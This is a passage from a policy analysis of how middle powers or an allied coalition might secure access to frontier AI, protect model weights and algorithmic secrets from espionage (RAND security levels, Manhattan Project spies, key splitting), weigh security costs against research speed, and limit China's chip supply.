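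A successful follower could make the race worse. Leicht points out that if it released its models openly four months after the Americans, everyone would have each dangerous capability four months after it first appeared. American companies would have only those four months to earn money from a model and to repair the weaknesses it could exploit, so they would have more reason to hurry.

### Buying access

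Before the June cut-off, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argued that middle powers should compete in using AI rather than building it. Leicht still prefers this. To secure access to the models, he proposes that a country help an American company build a large data centre quickly, ideally a gigawatt within one to two years. In return, the company would promise customers in that country the same models at the same time as American customers.

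Leicht would make these deals with companies rather than with the US government. He told 80,000 Hours that Britain's technology agreement with Washington ran into trouble when the Americans brought food standards into the talks. A company with a contract and a costly data centre abroad would also have its own reasons to lobby against export controls. As of June 2026, nobody had signed a deal with such a guarantee.

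Leicht calls the Fable case a "red herring" because American customers lost the model too, so the cutoff would not have broken a promise of equal access. But the directive applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell who was foreign. A company that could check would have had to cut off only its foreign customers, which is what equal access should prevent. No contract could have overridden the order, though companies with more to lose abroad might have persuaded the government to narrow it.

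In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), Caffarra criticises the view that Europe should offer almost anything in return for American models, including cheap energy and easier permits for American data centres. Leicht later proposed combining European industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. Caffarra calls this a recipe for further capture in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). If European companies gave up their data and redesigned their factories around one supplier's models, they would indeed find it harder to leave when the terms changed.

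### Bargaining together

Forethought advises middle powers not to build their own frontier AI, because catching up would be very hard. In a newsletter essay, it recommends that they bargain for access to American AI, since the United States needs their help against China. In return, they could host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and support American foreign policy. They would also need a credible alternative, and China is the only other source of frontier AI. If the United States refused, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

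That threat might work, but carrying it out would shorten the American lead over China, leaving American developers less time for precautions. It would also frighten the United States, and so increase what the race model calls enmity.

Forethought also proposes that middle powers demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to attack or dominate other countries. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. But to make this commitment binding, it would have to give up the ability to retrain or replace the system, which would mean permanently ceding military power to an AI. Outsiders would find this almost impossible to verify, and their bargaining power would shrink as the American lead grew.

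Guywj would begin with a coalition that pools its members' strengths to bargain for access. The Netherlands would bring ASML, South Korea memory chips, Japan equipment, Canada and Norway energy, and Germany industrial data. Washington could get members to leave one at a time, as it could with Leicht's project, but a failure would cost much less than $500 billion. If the members stayed together and still didn't get access, they could use the same alliance to build their own AI.

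But at Leicht's rate of an extra $100 billion for every six months of delay, two years of bargaining would raise the project's cost to about $900 billion. By then, the coalition might also have used up its best threats or given American companies time to find other suppliers. Guywj's plan makes most sense if the talks have a short deadline or a good chance of success.

Brookings proposes that middle powers share some large training runs and computing centres but concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers care about who controls a system. The United States could resist even this. A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, would tell partners that they cannot combine membership of Pax Silica, a US-led supply chain group, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter seems to be aimed at a Chinese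 organisation, but its wording could also cover a laboratory shared by middle powers. Nobody outside the government knows whether Washington will send it.

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he would switch to the $500 billion project if governments really wanted it and access deals were clearly failing, for example because Washington blocked them or stopped chips from reaching data centres in allied countries. By then, however, the project would be unable to buy the chips it needed. A coalition that waits until it is sure it cannot rely on the United States may therefore face a chip ban before it starts building.

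## How a shared project could leak

A coalition's lead is useful only while outsiders can't copy its work. Each ally that joins gives spies more people and places to target. But a joint project would replace several companies that are hard to protect, so its secrets might be at least as safe as theirs are now.

### Weights, ideas and plans

The project would have three kinds of secret:

| Secret | How it gets out | What an outsider gains |
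|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Somebody copies the file | A working model at once, without the cost of training it |
| Algorithmic ideas | People talk, change jobs or mislay documents | Better models of its own, if it has the chips and engineers to build them |
| Plans and test results | Staff or officials disclose them | Knowledge of the project's pace, its pauses and its models' weaknesses |

Weights are easier to guard than ideas. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A developer can keep such a file on a few servers and watch for large transfers. An idea may fit into a few sentences, and it exists in code, documents, messages and the memory of everyone who has worked with it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues see no strong link between an idea's value and how hard it is to steal (*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND, 2026).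 The central mechanism of the Transformer was simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. A developer also can't take an idea back from someone who resigns, and may never learn that a rival has it.

Stolen ideas can be worth more than stolen weights in the long run, because ideas improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training with human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model to give better answers. A state that had stolen this technique before its publication could have made all its own models much more useful.

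Some ideas lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently. Secrecy also can't protect everything about a model once it is on sale. Competitors could see for themselves that reasoning models worked, and distillation lets them train their own models using only another model's answers.

Leaked plans could also do harm, because an outsider that knew the coalition was about to stop for six months of tests would know when to speed up its own work. But the coalition might want to disclose some information itself. Belfield suggests showing adversaries edited risk assessments and test results to reassure them that the project is peaceful.

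### The five security levels

RAND grades a developer by the strongest attacker it can probably stop. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), with a rough estimate of what each class of attacker can spend on one operation:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
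| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

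The most capable states can each carry out more than 100 operations of the fourth kind a year, but only a handful of the fifth. A project that might decide which country leads the world in AI would be an obvious target for one of those few, so it would probably need level 5. Even level 5 means only that a developer could plausibly claim to stop most operations of the fifth kind.

No company had reached level 3 in September 2024, according to Belfield. In August 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that four leading developers relied on their security to keep dangerous models from extremists, although some did not even claim to be safe from hacker groups. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, puts frontier companies at roughly level 3, which leaves them exposed to states. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised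 group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, but Anthropic had restricted this model because it was dangerous.

Anthropic seems to consider its current security inadequate for its next model. In its November 2026 prospectus, the company said it had delayed pretraining to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei also named alignment as a reason and said no particular incident had caused the delay.

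Outsiders can't easily check companies' claims about their own security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Ideas are probably less well protected than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already take the measures that levels 1 and 2 require for ideas, but describe level 3 as something developers could begin to implement.

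Level 5 is still a goal. The first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026, and IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national sprint to reach that level.

### What each member adds

Every new member brings people who need to know something about the project, such as engineers at its data centres, officials who brief ministers, and experts who check the tests. If the project sends complete models to licensed organisations in each country, as Belfield suggests it might, every one of those organisations must be as secure as the project itself, because a thief can target whichever is least secure.

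Vetting staff also becomes harder. Belfield points out that many government facilities require staff to be citizens, or even to have been born in the country, and to have no close friends or family in hostile states. A project founded by nine countries could not require all its staff to share one citizenship. Each government would have to trust the others' background checks and trust their courts to punish leaks.

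The members' intelligence services would help protect the project, so they would learn about its work and its weaknesses. A foreign agent inside any of those services might learn the same things. Members could also spy on the project themselves. The United States cut Britain off from nuclear cooperation in 1946, so an ally would have good reason to keep private records of everything its staff learned, in case Washington expelled it.

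### An illustrative calculation

Suppose everyone with access has the same yearly chance p of leaking an important secret, and one person's decision has no effect on another's. With N people over T years, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in any year, a project with 3,000 people has about a 70 per cent chance of at least one leak in four years, even though each person is very unlikely to leak. With 300 people, the chance is about 11 per cent.

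The number of people with access matters more here than their nationality. If 800 of the 3,000 had access only because eight allies had joined, excluding those 800 would lower the chance of a leak from 70 to 59 per cent. The result changes if some members are much less careful than others. Adding 100 people who each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking per year would raise the overall chance from 70 to 80 per cent.

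The assumption that people leak independently is doubtful, because an unpopular war or a political scandal could turn many of them against the project at the same time. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance of calm conditions, in which p is 0.5 in 10,000, and a one in ten chance of a crisis, in which p is 5.5 in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one leak among 3,000 people falls to about 51 per cent. But a crisis would produce six or seven leaks on average. Shared causes make leaks cluster, so a coalition may keep its secrets for years and then lose most of them at once.

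Leaks can depend on one another in other ways. One spy may recruit a friend, or one arrest may frighten others into silence. A foreign intelligence service also looks for the few people most likely to help, rather than approaching staff at random, and a longer staff list gives it more people to choose from.

### Who leaked the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had foreign partners and an enormous staff, and it leaked badly. Klaus Fuchs, a communist who had fled Germany, was already working on Britain's bomb project and passing its secrets to the Soviet Union when he became a British citizen in 1942. He went to the United States with the British mission in late 1943, and from August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The Americans had relied on British assurances about him. Belfield calls Fuchs perhaps the most important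 of the Manhattan Project spies, and his case is the best argument against admitting allies.

But Theodore Hall, an American physicist hired from Harvard at 18, also gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb's design. He sought out Soviet contacts himself in late 1944. David Greenglass, an American machinist at Los Alamos, also spied, and in 2019 historians identified a fourth spy there, the American engineer Oscar Seborer. Without the British mission, the Soviet Union would have lost its best source in the laboratory but kept three others.

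About two dozen British staff worked at Los Alamos and one of them, Fuchs, was a spy, compared with three spies among roughly 2,000 Americans. The British proportion is higher, but a single case is too few to establish a rate. Fuchs was also a senior scientist, so it would be fairer to compare the British with American scientists than with the whole American staff.

The Manhattan Project's size doesn't explain its leaks well either. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. Much of the most damaging information came from Los Alamos, a small part of the project. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted that scientists there be free to discuss their work across groups, because the design problems required it. Fuchs and Hall both had wide access and sympathised with the Soviet Union. Their shared ideology made both of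 them more likely to leak, and the simple calculation leaves out shared causes like this.

The record at Los Alamos also suggests that 1 in 10,000 may be optimistic. The laboratory had four known spies among some 2,000 people over about two years, or roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. At that rate, a project with only 300 people would have a 70 per cent chance of a leak in four years. Los Alamos is an extreme case, since people remember it because it leaked, but a project to build AGI would attract at least as much foreign interest.

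The leaks also took years to discover. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, and the public did not learn about Hall until the mid-1990s. A coalition could lose its lead without knowing it, and then pause development for tests it no longer had time to complete.

Britain and the United States also punished the spies differently. A British court could sentence Fuchs to no more than 14 years, and he moved to East Germany after his release in 1959. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, Greenglass's brother-in-law and sister. Members of a joint project would need to agree on what counts as a crime and how severely to punish it.

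### How the Five Eyes share secrets

In March 1946, Britain and the United States agreed to keep sharing intercepted foreign communications and the methods for decoding them, five months before the McMahon Act cut Britain off from American nuclear work. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade, and the partnership still exists. It probably lasted partly because every partner kept supplying listening stations and intelligence the others needed, whereas the Americans could build bombs without Britain. An ally that contributed only money and early ideas to an AI project would be in the weaker position Britain held in nuclear work.

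Members of the partnership normally share material with each other, but a government can reserve some for its own citizens, and a partner that receives a secret needs permission to pass it on. Belfield argues that allies have reassured the US government about their security well enough to sustain deep trust, and would base an AI partnership on similar arrangements.

The Five Eyes intelligence partnership has survived serious leaks from several members. Kim Philby, Britain's intelligence liaison in Washington from 1949 to 1951, was a Soviet agent. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold the partners' secrets to Russia for more than four years before his arrest in 2012. A year later Edward Snowden, an American contractor, gave journalists a huge number of files from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners.

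An AI project might not recover from a leak as easily as an intelligence agency. Much intelligence goes out of date, and agencies can change their codes and methods, but stolen model weights keep working. Four of the nine founding countries Forethought proposes (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea) are outside the Five Eyes, so the project couldn't simply adopt rules that all its members already followed.

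### One target instead of several

A joint project might still be safer than the present arrangement, in which an outsider can try to steal model weights from several frontier companies and needs to succeed at only one. If there are four companies and each has a 10 per cent chance a year of losing its weights, the chance that at least one does is about 34 per cent a year. A single project with three times the risk of each company would have a 30 per cent chance, which is still slightly lower.

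The comparison is too favourable to the single project in two ways. An outsider that now divides its effort among several companies would concentrate it all on the project. And a theft from the project could yield the combined work of all the companies, whereas a thief who robs the second-best company gets only the second-best model. The argument also assumes that the members close their other frontier programmes, and if they don't, the project is an additional target.

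Governments may also be better at guarding secrets. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that stopping determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Intelligence agencies know how foreign spies work, and governments can impose vetting that private employers often cannot. Belfield therefore ranks a purely national project as the most secure, followed by an allied project and then private companies. Forethought adds that a monopoly on AGI development would make the weights easier to protect.

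Governments have lost valuable digital secrets too. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, which had some of the best protection in the world. Like model weights, the tools were files that worked for whoever had them, and criminals soon used them in attacks across many countries. Belfield's ranking seems right for a project that American security agencies run from the start, but it is less convincing for one that leaves security to nine governments with different standards.

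### Fewer people, compartments and sites

The simplest remedy is to give fewer people access, which in the illustrative calculation reduces the risk from 70 to 11 per cent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that many techniques are useful only if large numbers of engineers can work with them. AI agents could help by doing work that now takes thousands of people. But an AI assistant that can read the whole codebase might reveal one team's secrets to another, and an agent that does most of the research would have access to most of the secrets.

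Compartments limit what any one person can give away. Suppose the project divides its 3,000 people into ten groups of 300. The chance of at least one leak is still 70 per cent, but a single leak would expose only about a tenth of the secrets if they are evenly divided. RAND's levels for ideas require increasingly strict separation. At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. Level 3 adds formal access lists, and level 4 adds cryptographic barriers between groups. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That would hinder AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas, as the physicists at Los Alamos did.

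Strict compartments also make oversight harder. Allied governments can't check American power if their representatives see only a tenth of the project. Belfield warns that secrecy can prevent people from testing mistaken beliefs, such as the American fear during the Cold War that the Soviet Union had more bombers and missiles than the United States.

A partial solution is to give people only the secrets they need for their role. Board members need plans and test results to decide whether to release a model, but they don't need the weights or the training methods. Admitting more governments would then mainly increase the risk of leaking plans and test results, which does less lasting damage than leaking weights or training methods. This would work less well for allies that joined to learn how to build frontier AI.

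Using fewer sites would also reduce the risk of theft. If each site that holds a complete model had a 2 per cent chance a year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft over four years would be about 8 per cent with one site and 52 per cent with nine. Belfield's plan to keep the clusters in the United States would therefore make theft less likely than Forethought's plan to put half the data centres abroad, but it would make an American takeover easier.

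### Splitting the weights

To protect the model from both outsiders and the host country, Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, giving each founder one part, and requiring two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to unlock them. In practice, splitting the key would be easier than splitting the weights, because the weights file is enormous.

A standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Let the key be the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and give each member a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Any two members can draw the line and read off the key. To require six members, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine:

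f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The coefficients a₁ to a₅ are random, and member number i receives the value f(i). (Real systems do this arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, so that five parts together still reveal nothing.)

A thief with a 10 per cent chance of stealing each part, independently of the others, would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of getting at least six of the nine. But if all nine governments stored their parts with the same software, one flaw could expose them all. The rule would also let six allies unlock the model without the United States. Washington would dislike that and would probably insist that nobody could use the key without its part, which would give it a veto over every use of the model.

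Splitting the key protects only stored weights. The weights must be unlocked to run the model, so once the members agree to unlock them, whoever controls a data centre could try to copy them. Forethought proposes the scheme only if it is technically feasible. Belfield describes a variant of the chip locks that could serve as kill switches. In this variant, chips would begin a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Similar locks could require approval to run finished models.

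Ideas can't be locked this way. A member with enough chips and researchers who remembered the methods could train a new model without anyone else's key. The United States would be in the best position to do this.

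## What security costs in money and in speed

A joint project can protect its secrets better by spending more and working more slowly. Whether this tradeoff is reasonable depends on how much of the budget goes to security, how much slower research becomes, and how much a leak would reveal.

Leaked models and ideas lose value over time because, as Sytsma (2026) explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once a developer has demonstrated it. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips deliver 1.3 times the performance per dollar, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $2.6 billion in a year and less than $700 million in two. A project therefore gains most by protecting its newest models and ideas. But stolen weights can do harm beyond the lost lead, because thieves can remove a model's safety training,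 as Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, points out in the talk *Security*.

### The price of level 5

A project that expects attacks from the most capable states needs level 5 security, and nobody seems to have published a detailed price for it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government and private partners build full-scale level 5 data centres for "tens of billions" of dollars. Nevo led RAND's 2024 study of security levels, but the figure is a rough guess with no breakdown, and it's unclear whether it includes the chips. If it means $20–90 billion, that is 4 to 18 per cent of Leicht's $500 billion budget.

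Another way to estimate the cost is to start with the price of ordinary buildings. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) cites an average construction cost of $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, before chips, servers and networking. At that price, the buildings for Leicht's 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost about $54–64 billion. If we assume that security adds 50 per cent to that, the extra $27–32 billion would be about 6 per cent of the project's budget. Even doubling the cost of the buildings would add only 11 to 13 per cent to the total. Leicht does not list security as a separate item and allows only for "somewhat secure datacenters".

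The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes in more detail what the money would buy. It calls for a network with no outside connections. The buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with radio shielding and normally no windows. Only people with the highest clearance could enter without an escort, and two of them would always have to be present. The AI chips would have to protect their memory even from the computers that control them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the processors in those computers for this protection, and commercial designs do not cover physical attacks.

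The standard gives no prices. The task force's goal is for developers to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch it on within six months. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported after RAND's 2024 study that the necessary measures could take five years to deploy.

Securing data centres that only run finished models seems easier than the rest of the task. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that level 5 security was "currently not possible", but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes level 5 data centres of this kind that engineers could build now with proven technology. They would have fixed software and few outside connections, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency services and pilot projects.

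| What the estimate covers | Figure | Type of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale level 5 data centres | Tens of billions of dollars | Guess | Nevo |
| Ordinary buildings, without chips | $10.7 million per megawatt | Industry average | PitchBook |
| Option of level 5 for frontier developers | 2028 or 2029 | Goal | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* |
| Deployment of the necessary measures | Possibly five years | Expert judgement | SecurityWeek |
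| Level 5 for running finished models | Possible now | Engineering design | RAND |

### Fixed costs, members and sites

Many security costs don't depend on the number of countries involved. Engineers have to develop secure chips, check the software for flaws and find ways to detect poisoned training data, and every site can use the results. But each site needs its own shielded building, guards and cleared staff. Each new member also adds people to vet and monitor, and its intelligence service has to work with the others.

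Suppose the shared development costs $10 billion, each site $3 billion and each member $0.5 billion. These prices are invented, but they show how the costs add up:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies working separately, one site each | 4 × (10 + 3) | $52 billion |
| One project with nine members and four sites | 10 + (4 × 3) + (9 × 0.5) | $26.5 billion |
| One project with nine members and nine sites | 10 + (9 × 3) + (9 × 0.5) | $41.5 billion |

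In this example, the joint project is cheaper because it pays for development once. Five extra sites add $15 billion to its cost, while having nine members instead of one adds only $4 billion. If the shared development cost $1 billion, the nine-member project with four sites would cost $17.5 billion, more than the $16 billion the four companies would pay in total. The companies could also reduce their costs by sharing the development work without merging.

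Companies have reasons to spend too little on security. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, notes that a company does not bear all the harm when a theft damages national security and its competitors. Nevo adds that a company that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind rivals that don't. Both problems would be less severe in a joint project, because governments would own it and its members would have closed their competing programmes.

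Large fixed costs are hardest on small projects. The new European laboratory's initial funding, a little over €1 billion, is a small fraction of even the lowest reading of Nevo's figure. A laboratory of that size would have to borrow another country's designs or accept weaker security.

Using many sites can also slow training. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* keeps systems with direct access to the weights within one building and deliberately uses a narrow connection to limit what can leave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. The standard warns that this could make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites, though it speculates that sites might train separately and exchange results by disk once a day.

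This is a problem for Forethought's plan to put half the data centres outside the United States. The project could still have one site train the main model while others run finished models or test new methods. But the host of the training site would then have more power than its share of the chips suggests, and the members would probably argue harder over where to put that site.

### How security slows research

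Many level 5 rules interfere with ordinary research. Researchers would have to test each program and get it cryptographically signed before running it in the areas that hold the weights, so they could not write a few lines of code and immediately try them out there. They would also have to hold outside data in a separate area until it passed automated screening, and people would review anything suspicious.

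These rules could slow safety research in particular. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need direct access to its weights, so they would work under the strictest rules. Training needs the same access, but AI systems could test new methods elsewhere on the secure network, where the rules are looser. So a project might find better algorithms quickly while its researchers waited for permission to examine the models it already had.

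Protecting ideas restricts people even more. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit foreign travel, require staff to report personal relationships, and allow remote work only from approved fixed locations. At level 5, nobody could work remotely on protected ideas, and some staff might have to live on site. If recruits wanted 20 per cent more pay to accept such conditions, Leicht's $65 billion staff budget would rise by $13 billion, and some recruits might refuse whatever the pay.

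Vetting also delays hiring. Thiergart considers American clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry and thinks the industry could not replace its many technical staff who are not US citizens. An international project could help with the citizenship problem if its members accepted each other's background checks. Thiergart also doubts that frontier engineers would move to the desert to be near a data centre.

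Level 4 protection for ideas also rules out AI coding assistants that run on another company's computers. An American-led project could use its own models instead, but a middle-power project would depend on foreign AI agents at first. Leicht suggests the middle-power project could run some of these agents on its own chips, which would fit the security rules better. The American supplier would then have to trust a potential competitor with its model.

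False alarms could be expensive too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring methods may not cope with the amount of data in AI systems, and that lost computing time makes it harder to decide how to contain a suspected breach. If Leicht's $275–300 billion of chips and data centres lasted four years, each idle day would waste about $200 million. One false alarm a month that stopped all work for a day would cost about $2.4 billion a year and slow the project by about 3 per cent.

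There is little measured evidence of how much security slows work overall. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relied on expert judgement, and only one of the 20 participants in their workshop had expertise in AI research. Thiergart calls the loss of productivity from full compartmentalisation "prohibitive" but gives no figure. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run is a real example, but the company used the time for alignment as well as security.

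Los Alamos provides striking but weak evidence that secrecy slows work. Young technicians there ran punched-card calculations for the atomic bomb without knowing what the numbers meant. Richard Feynman later recalled that they had completed three problems in nine months. After security officials allowed him to explain the purpose, the group completed nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. The technicians worked at night and invented better methods. But Feynman had also taken over the group, which began running several problems at once, so secrecy doesn't explain the whole difference.

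Secure communication can be fast. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, the time such reports took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel could quickly warn a project's board about a dangerous model. It would help less with everyday research, which depends on long conversations among people who don't know in advance what they will need from each other.

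Experts disagree less about the facts than this lack of measurements might suggest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that supporters of strong security generally didn't deny that it would be expensive, and those worried about the cost generally didn't deny the need for protection. The two groups disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost in particular cases.

### When a slowdown is worth it

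Whether security is worth the delay depends on how much it slows the coalition and how much of the lead it protects from theft. As a simplified example with illustrative numbers, suppose security slows a coalition by 10 per cent for 24 months, while an outsider moves as fast as the coalition would have moved without it. The coalition loses 2.4 months of its lead. If security removes a 50 per cent chance of losing a six-month lead to theft, it saves three months on average, so it is worth the delay.

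In general, security is worth the slowdown if

d × T < q × L

Here d is the share of speed lost, T is the length of the project in months, q is the reduction in the chance of a theft that wipes out the lead, and L is the lead in months. Small changes can reverse the result:

| Change from the first example | Months lost to security | Months saved on average | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 3.0 | Yes |
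| Lead of 4 months instead of 6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | No |
| Lead of 8 months | 2.4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Project of 36 months instead of 24 | 3.6 | 3.0 | No |
| Slowdown of 20 per cent instead of 10 | 4.8 | 3.0 | No |
| Chance of theft falls by 30 points instead of 50 | 2.4 | 1.8 | No |

With the other numbers unchanged, slowing down to protect secrets makes sense only if the lead is longer than 4.8 months. The American lead over China is probably between four and eight months, so an American-led coalition's lead may or may not be long enough. A middle-power project has no lead, so by this measure alone it should not slow down to protect its secrets until it has caught up. It would still need enough security to keep dangerous models away from criminals.

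The result for the longer project assumes that the chance of theft stays at 50 per cent, but spies would also have more time. If the monthly risk stayed the same, the chance would rise to about 65 per cent over 36 months. Security would then save 3.9 months on average and slow the project by 3.6, so it would still be worth it. In projects longer than about three and a half years, security would lose more time than it saved, because the slowdown keeps adding up while the chance of theft can never exceed 100 per cent.

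Comparing average leads can also mislead a coalition that needs a certain amount of time at the end. In the first example, the coalition finishes with 3.6 months of lead with security, and has an even chance of six months or nothing without it. If its final tests take three months, the secure project is certain to have enough time and the insecure one has a 50 per cent chance. If the tests take five months, the secure project never has enough time, while the insecure one still has an even chance. A coalition therefore needs to know how long its tests will take before deciding how much speed to give up for security.

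The formula accounts only for months of lead. If criminals could use a stolen AI model to attack hospitals or make weapons, a coalition might accept a much larger slowdown than the formula justifies. But level 5 is not guaranteed to stop every attack, so q could be disappointingly small despite the expense.

### Whether security can wait

A coalition would lose less time if it switched on the strictest rules only near the end. If the rules slowed it by 10 per cent for the last 12 months, they would delay it by 1.2 months. That delay would be worth it if the rules removed at least a 20 per cent chance of losing a six-month lead. The task force's plan to make level 5 available first and activate it later follows this logic. Nevo also argues that developing the option does not in itself slow AI progress.

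Waiting to tighten security is dangerous because later rules can't recover ideas that spies stole in the first year. Activating level 5 also takes six months, about as long as the American lead, so a coalition would have to start well before its models became the main target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant for a developer that is approaching full automation of its research, when progress might become hardest to predict.

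The main disagreement is over how much security a project must build in from the start. The standard's drafters think that level 5 capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". Chip designers need years to add security features, and once they have settled a design, new customers can't influence it. IAPS agrees that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only way.

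Others think some protection could come later. Nevo wants a study of which existing government and commercial buildings could be converted, followed by small pilot data centres that would run models but not pretrain them. The pilots would be partly for emergencies, to house models that turn out after training to need protection. The inference data centres that RAND describes could also do this, which suggests that a coalition could protect a finished model at fairly short notice even if it could not train the next one securely.

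Retrofitted defences are also more promising for protecting model weights than for protecting ideas. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* studies hidden ways to get information out of a data centre, such as radio emissions. It finds that defences become much cheaper if a leak of a few kilobits per second is acceptable. At 5 kilobits per second, a thief would need about 100 years to copy a two-terabyte model, but only 16 seconds to send a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method. MIRI's analysis concerns inspectors who monitor a data centre under a treaty and need only a good chance of catching its owner. A project defending itself against spies has a harder task, because a single theft may be enough to defeat it.

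The timing problem is worst for a coalition that starts by hiring existing companies, because this faster route leaves secrets less protected when a quick start matters most. In the hurried schedule, the coalition could take charge of the companies' work in July 2028. Their data centres would already be built, and the task force hopes to make level 5 available in 2028 or 2029. A new developer could design its buildings for level 5, but its first chips would start work in July 2029 at the earliest.

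If secure construction delayed a new data centre by a year, the delay would be longer than the American lead. It would be better to finish the designs before the money for construction arrives, but in July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, was still drafting its guidance on AI data centre security, so US builders had no final official guideline to follow.

Members would also have to decide early what each site is for. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) urges governments to settle which kinds of AI work can go in which countries before investments become too costly to reverse. A site meant only for ordinary commercial models could do without level 5 construction, but if members later wanted to train a frontier model there, they might have to rebuild it or move the work to another country.

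Some preparation would be useful even if no coalition followed. Governments could start testing shielded data centres, funding more secure chips and developing faster background checks, and companies could use the results. Nevo wants the White House to coordinate such work over two to three years, but considers each step worth taking on its own. Countries that might join could also start agreeing on common vetting rules, which would shorten the wait for foreign staff if they later signed a treaty.

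## The power left outside: excluding it, deterring it or making a deal

An American-led coalition would probably start four to eight months ahead of China. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety work, and Lifland wants many years. To get that much time, the coalition could hold China back, use payments or threats to get it to stop, or agree on limits for both sides. A middle-power coalition has fewer options, because the United States and China are both ahead of it and the United States supplies its chips.

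### Holding back the outsider's chips

The United States already limits which AI chips China can buy. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month the Commerce Department extended its controls to data centres abroad, where Chinese companies had been renting chips they could not import.

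Such controls set China back by roughly the time it needs to replace the compute it loses. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips account for about a third of China's compute. If China's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, removing all of these chips would set it back by about two months. At that growth rate, a six-month setback would require cutting China's compute by 71 per cent, and a one-year setback would require cutting it by 92 per cent.

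Controls achieve more if they slow growth year after year. Suppose they cut the growth of China's training compute from 4-fold a year to 2-fold, while its algorithms still improved 3-fold a year. Its effective compute would then grow 6-fold a year instead of 12-fold, which is 72 per cent of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. A coalition that kept up its pace would gain more than three months of lead a year.

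So far, the controls seem to have limited China's chip supply more than its AI progress. The American advantage in chips has kept growing, yet Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, partly through distillation. The rule on rented chips has applied only since 19 November, so it is too early to measure its effect. Moonshot expected its major releases to take twice as long, which suggests the rule could matter a great deal, but that forecast assumes the company loses all its access to chips abroad.

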